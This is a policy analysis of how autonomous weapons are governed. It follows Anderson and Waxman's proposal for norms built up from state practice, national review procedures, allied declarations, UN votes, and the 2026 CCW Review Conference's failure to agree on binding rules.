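The new version's definition of an autonomous weapon will determine which weapons need a senior review. A narrower definition could exempt some weapons even if no requirement were relaxed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition to include software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would cover some of the targeting software that a review of weapons alone can miss.

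### Two precedents that later governments reversed

Anderson and Waxman offered American policies on cluster munitions and landmines as models for public commitments that balance military and humanitarian needs, though both policies have an uneven history.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In 2008 the Pentagon announced that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bombs unexploded. In November 2017 it abandoned the deadline because it had too few replacements, and let commanders approve the use of older stocks. In 2023 President Joe Biden sent Ukraine cluster munitions with a failure rate that the Pentagon put at up to 2.35%.

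American landmine policy has changed with the presidency. In 2004 George W. Bush's administration promised that by the end of 2010 the United States would give up mines that stay active indefinitely, but it kept those that destroy or deactivate themselves. In 2014 Barack Obama ruled out antipersonnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. Trump lifted that limit in 2020 and Biden restored it in 2022, though he approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in 2024.

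The 1% limit was the kind of testable standard that Anderson wants for autonomous weapons. Because it was public, everyone could see when the Pentagon gave it up, but publicity did not prevent the change. The landmine policy held up better in one respect, since none of these decisions brought back long-lived mines. By then the armed forces had alternatives to those mines, but not yet to the older cluster munitions. Published limits on autonomous weapons would likewise probably last longest where the armed forces have the least need for the restricted weapons.

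### What other states have published

Australia has been among the countries most open about their procedures. In 2018 it gave the states meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) a paper on how it reviews weapons. A second paper, in 2019, described control over an autonomous weapon as a series of measures, from design and testing to training, rules of engagement and targeting. Other countries could adopt a similar system without Australia revealing anything about its weapons.

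Britain published a guide to its weapons reviews in 2016. In a 2022 policy, the government opposed weapons that use AI without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". Its earlier military doctrine had reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent, which excluded practically everything in development. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised that definition as out of step with those of other governments, which it could do only because the Defence Ministry had published it. Even so, in 2024 the government declined a later committee's request to adopt a working definition.

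The Dutch government consulted two advisory councils and published their report in 2015. The councils supported meaningful human control but found that people could exercise it when they planned an attack and chose the weapon. This is close to the American idea of human judgment, despite the different wording. The councils also called for more openness about weapons reviews, as Anderson and Waxman had.

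China and Russia have disclosed far less about their procedures. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, China described the weapons of concern as lethal, entirely outside human control, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban based on this description would restrict almost nothing. Russia argued in 2019 that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control. The papers show that the major powers are far apart, but neither explains how its country tests weapons.

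Human Rights Watch counted many countries with their own positions by 2023, and dozens interested in a treaty. More countries have stated their views, as Anderson hoped, but many of them support the kind of agreement he wanted to postpone.

### Checking the results

A published procedure does not show whether officials followed it or how strict they were. For example, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had needed senior review. Perhaps the armed forces were not developing any autonomous weapons, or perhaps every candidate fell under an exemption. Officials may also have classed some borderline systems as semi-autonomous. An outsider could not tell from the directive which explanation was right.

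Anderson and Waxman rely on outside pressure and sharing with allies to make up for some of this. Outside pressure most clearly affects published texts. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic could compare the two versions of the directive and identify ambiguities and loopholes. It is uncertain whether such criticism influenced the 2023 revision. The Department of Defense attributed the revision to changes in the department and the world, and to its own rules on reissuing directives, in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Critics have not visibly succeeded in getting the reviews themselves released.

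Allies can examine evidence that the public never sees, but they may want the same weapons. Sharing this evidence among allies also gives rivals no reason to believe that the reviews are honest.

Congress can do more than either, because it controls the Pentagon's budget and its committees can see classified material. A law passed in 2024 requires the department to report to Congress through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators have also drafted a requirement to give notice of waivers, in U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. More rules may follow, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. Foreign governments would still have to trust Congress to notice problems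 and act on them.

The Pentagon could disclose more without describing any weapon. It released a figure in 2019, when the figure was zero, and it could publish each year how many systems it had reviewed, approved with conditions or rejected. If a small number risked exposing a secret programme, it could combine several years. Outsiders still could not judge individual decisions, but they would learn whether the reviews take place and whether any weapon fails them.

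## How shared practice is meant to become international rules

Governments could publish all their policies and still follow different rules. Anderson expects common rules to develop in stages. Each state first sets standards for its own weapons. Technically advanced states then compare their standards in informal talks, and experts may help by drafting guidance on how existing law applies. As the standards converge, states can write them into a common text, which would mostly record what they already do.

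In an invented example, three allied navies have autonomous weapons that hunt submarines. One navy makes its weapon shut down after two hours without a target, another allows six hours, and the third sets no limit. They compare trial results and find that most mistaken attacks come after the second hour, when the weapon has drifted out of the area its crew had checked. The other two navies adopt the two-hour limit. If all three later write the limit into an agreement, none has to change its practice, and they can show other states the evidence for it.

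Anderson and Waxman wanted the talks to start among "responsible states", such as the United States and its NATO and Asian allies. They argued that governments would speak more freely if nobody claimed to be making law. Anderson added in 2016 that officials hedge as soon as they suspect a discussion will lead to a treaty. He would approach other states later and cautiously, on the understanding that the talks were provisional.

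Anderson and Waxman call this method slow and "unapologetically state-centric". Their main defense of it is that states are more likely to obey the resulting rules. In their view, states will not comply with a text for long unless it largely codifies standards they have already converged on.

States would find such a text easy to obey partly because it required little of them. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance with treaties in general may only mean that states promised what they would have done anyway. In the navy example, the improvement came when two navies tightened their rules, before the agreement. Anderson's method therefore depends on whether comparing standards makes any state stricter, and later compliance with a treaty would not show whether it had.

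### The three tiers

In 2014, Anderson and colleagues divided the work among three tiers:

- The highest is an international instrument. At a minimum, it would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that they are not inherently illegal and that customary law requires states to review them. It could also tell commanders what they must know before using such a weapon, or require a human override, a mechanism that disables the weapon, or sensors of a minimum quality.
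- At the national tier, each government makes its own rules on the same matters. It publishes the general policy and keeps sensitive details secret.
- The third tier consists of the defence industry, including companies that make components, and the armed forces. Companies need to know which systems they should not build, and armed forces need operating procedures and rules of engagement.

Rules would mostly pass from the higher tiers to the lower ones, but Anderson and colleagues wanted all three tiers to develop at the same time, because often only engineers and soldiers understand the practical problems. Diplomats might agree, for instance, that every autonomous weapon must disable itself when it loses contact with its operator. Engineers would object that an enemy could then disarm the weapon by jamming its radio. Soldiers might add that civilians could find the disabled weapon with its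 explosives still inside. If the diplomats had already finished their text, they would have to reopen it.

Advancing in parallel can still leave the treaty until last if work on the instrument begins as informal discussion and states settle the text only after their practice has converged. But even the minimum version poses a difficulty for the United States, which Anderson wants to lead the process. It denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, so it would have to change its position or remove that clause.

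### Expectations, custom and treaties

In 2012, Anderson and Waxman used "norms" to mean widely held expectations about lawful or ethical conduct, not binding rules. A shared practice becomes customary law only when states follow it because they believe the law requires it. If 50 states fit their weapons with an override because it prevents accidents, they have a common practice but no legal duty to continue it. A duty could emerge if they also began to describe the override as legally required and to protest when others left it out.

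In March 2011 the White House announced that it would apply Additional Protocol I's basic protections for detainees in international armed conflicts "out of a sense of legal obligation", the kind of statement that can help to create customary law. The United States made no such claim in its policy on cluster munitions. Anderson and Waxman mention both as ways of influencing other states, but they wanted standards for autonomous weapons to begin as good practice and thought customary law was a very long way off.

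Anderson's view of treaties changed between 2012 and 2017. In 2012 he and Waxman called ambitions for multilateral treaty regulation "misguided" and proposed non-binding norms instead. Two years later, with Reisner, they wrote that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually", although it might be a manual rather than a treaty. Writing alone in 2016, Anderson left open whether a treaty would ever codify the shared norms. He thought even informal discussions were many years premature if they were part of a treaty process. In 2017 he and Waxman accepted that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a new protocol to the CCW.

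He thus became more willing to accept a treaty, but only as the last step, if at all. This patience is somewhat at odds with the 2014 article, which described a "probably short-lived" opportunity to develop rules before armies fielded autonomous weapons in large numbers.

### The Tallinn Manual as a model

Anderson and colleagues used the *Tallinn Manual* as a model for the expert guidance. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia commissioned it from a group of independent lawyers led by Michael Schmitt, and it appeared in 2013. The group agreed on 95 non-binding rules and added commentaries that explain each one and record the members' disagreements. For autonomous weapons, Anderson and colleagues suggested a variant in which states would take part more directly and endorse the result.

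Such a group could work out what the duty of precautions requires a commander to know about a weapon's sensors before launching it. Some experts might think it enough to know the weapon's error rate in similar surroundings, while others might insist that the commander also understand what causes the errors. Governments could see from the commentary exactly where they had to choose.

The manual's later history gives the model mixed support. The Dutch government invited states to comment on drafts of the second edition, which came out in 2017 with 154 rules. But in 2018 the lawyers Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany examined 11 cyber operations and found that states had shown little willingness to rely on the manual's rules. More than 30 states have since published their own views of how international law applies to cyber operations, which is close to the kind of exchange Anderson wants. They still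 disagree on basic questions, such as whether violating another state's sovereignty is enough to make a cyber operation unlawful. Anderson thought the manual was more likely to lead to a treaty than to become customary law.

### What states have agreed

States have adopted several non-binding texts that resemble parts of Anderson's proposal, while a large majority has also supported UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

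| Date | Text or vote | Support |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | CCW guiding principles | Consensus of the parties |
| February 2023 | Call to action at the military AI summit in The Hague | Nearly 60 states, including the United States and China |
| 2023 | Draft articles submitted to the CCW | United States and six partners |
| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration on military AI | 58 states by November 2024 |
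| December 2023 | First General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstentions |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action at the Seoul summit | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| November 2025 | Committee vote on the third General Assembly resolution | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions |
| February 2026 | Declaration at the summit in A Coruña, Spain | 35 of 85 states attending, without the United States or China |

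The 11 guiding principles come close to the minimum instrument of 2014. The CCW's parties affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. They also repeated much of Article 36, but added the words "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state outside the Protocol took on no new duty.

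The United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea went into more detail in their draft articles. They ruled out autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians and described measures for using other systems lawfully, such as limits on targets, duration and area. They based the articles on existing law, as Anderson would have done, and most of them belong to the group of allies he wanted to take the lead.

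The Political Declaration follows his method most closely. Its endorsers agreed to measures such as legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, realistic testing and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and they planned to keep discussing how to carry these out. But the declaration covers all military AI, so a state can endorse it without explaining how it would treat a particular autonomous weapon. China and Russia have not endorsed it.

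These similarities do not show that officials took their ideas from Anderson, since American diplomats could have arrived at the same proposals independently. Anderson and Waxman noted that the Pentagon's directive drew on the department's own long-standing views of law and policy.

The summits have lost support among the states whose practice matters most. China joined the call to action in The Hague but not the Seoul blueprint, and the United States joined both but not the declaration in A Coruña. A norm that depends on voluntary support is vulnerable to such changes, especially when the state expected to lead it withdraws.

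Support for a treaty is broader. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) together asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what such an agreement should contain. The General Assembly resolutions do not ban anything, and some governments that voted for them oppose a treaty. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the third.

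### The 2026 Review Conference

From 2024 the CCW's expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised between meetings. The May 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the American term with the one treaty supporters prefer. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) described as heavily watered down. *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) still presented the material going to November's Review Conference as a possible basis for a future instrument.

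At the conference, many governments wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* showed wide support for binding rules. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how negotiators scaled back the proposal. By Thursday evening, they had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Under one draft, the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. The text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two o'clock on Saturday morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half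 past three.

The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status open. Drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) likewise reported that states could not agree to negotiate a binding agreement.

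Anderson had warned that starting formal talks too early would lock states into rigid positions. Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations, which fits that warning. But CCW parties had discussed these weapons for more than 12 years, starting with informal expert meetings in 2014, without bringing the major powers together. The consensus rule also strongly affected the outcome, since the same governments with the same views could probably have started negotiations under majority voting.

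Anderson wanted to codify detailed practices that states had already come to share, which is different from the similar-sounding proposal to codify existing law. The negotiators in Geneva had general principles but few such practices to record. If their text repeated those principles, Anderson's objection that the law of armed conflict already supplies them would apply.

### Whether practice lowers the standard

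The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in 2018 that armies can change norms without public debate, by how they design and use weapons and train operators. As a practice becomes routine, people begin to see it as appropriate. By the time diplomats discuss how much human control to require, armies may already have made a low level of control seem normal.

The main evidence comes from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Even so, armies kept using such systems, and few governments questioned whether they were lawful.

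Anderson's own account of defensive systems partly supports Bode and Huelss. In 2016 he wrote that the operator's supervision may be "more decorative than real" because the machine has to react so quickly. He added that nobody seriously disputed that it was legal to use these systems in their intended surroundings. Practice had thus made nominal supervision acceptable, at least for that use.

Anderson would reply that the results justify it. A ship that waits for a person to approve each shot may sink with everyone aboard, and there are often few civilians nearby. Anderson and Waxman also argued that the legal standard depends partly on the available technology, so better sensors could lead states to expect more care. This is a good answer where armies measure the harm their weapons do and share the results. If they keep the results secret, other states see only that the weapon is in use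 and may copy it without the precautions.

### Who sets the terms

Anderson's process gives most influence to the states that build the weapons. A country that doesn't build them might have autonomous weapons used on its territory, but would join the talks only after the allies had settled their standards. The first members would also decide which other states qualify as "responsible", which adds to the problem.

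Anderson and Waxman can answer that rules without the support of the states that have the weapons would protect nobody. Those states also have the test results and the engineers. These are good reasons to include them, but they don't justify leaving other states out. Countries that have experienced drone attacks also have evidence that the makers may lack, such as which objects the machines mistook for targets.

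It is also unclear how standards among allies would restrain their rivals. Anderson and Waxman imagined that China, Russia or another state might sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting, even if civilians are nearby. They hoped shared norms would make selling or using it more politically damaging. That might deter a buyer who needs American support, but probably not a government already under sanctions. An allied standard would still help the allies decide which weapons to refuse.

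### Whether convergence can keep up

Autonomous weapons are already in routine use, according to SIPRI, while the standards Anderson hoped for remain general. Once an army has bought thousands of weapons and trained its soldiers on them, it would have to replace equipment during a war or accept a disadvantage to meet a stricter standard.

Wider use also lets armies study real mistakes, and they can revise a shared technical standard faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. But armies have to disclose enough for others to learn from, which is hardest during a war because the enemy would learn from it too.

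Formal negotiation has not been faster. Under their new mandate, the CCW's parties may work until 2028 and still produce a nonbinding text. As Løvold recommends, a group of willing states could move sooner outside the CCW, though probably without Russia or the United States.

States could also combine the two methods by agreeing on a few binding rules now and leaving the technical details to practice. Anderson and colleagues proposed "core minimum standards" with room for the rest to develop. They wanted even the core to wait until practice had converged, but some rules, such as a duty to review every autonomous weapon, would not depend on how the technology develops.
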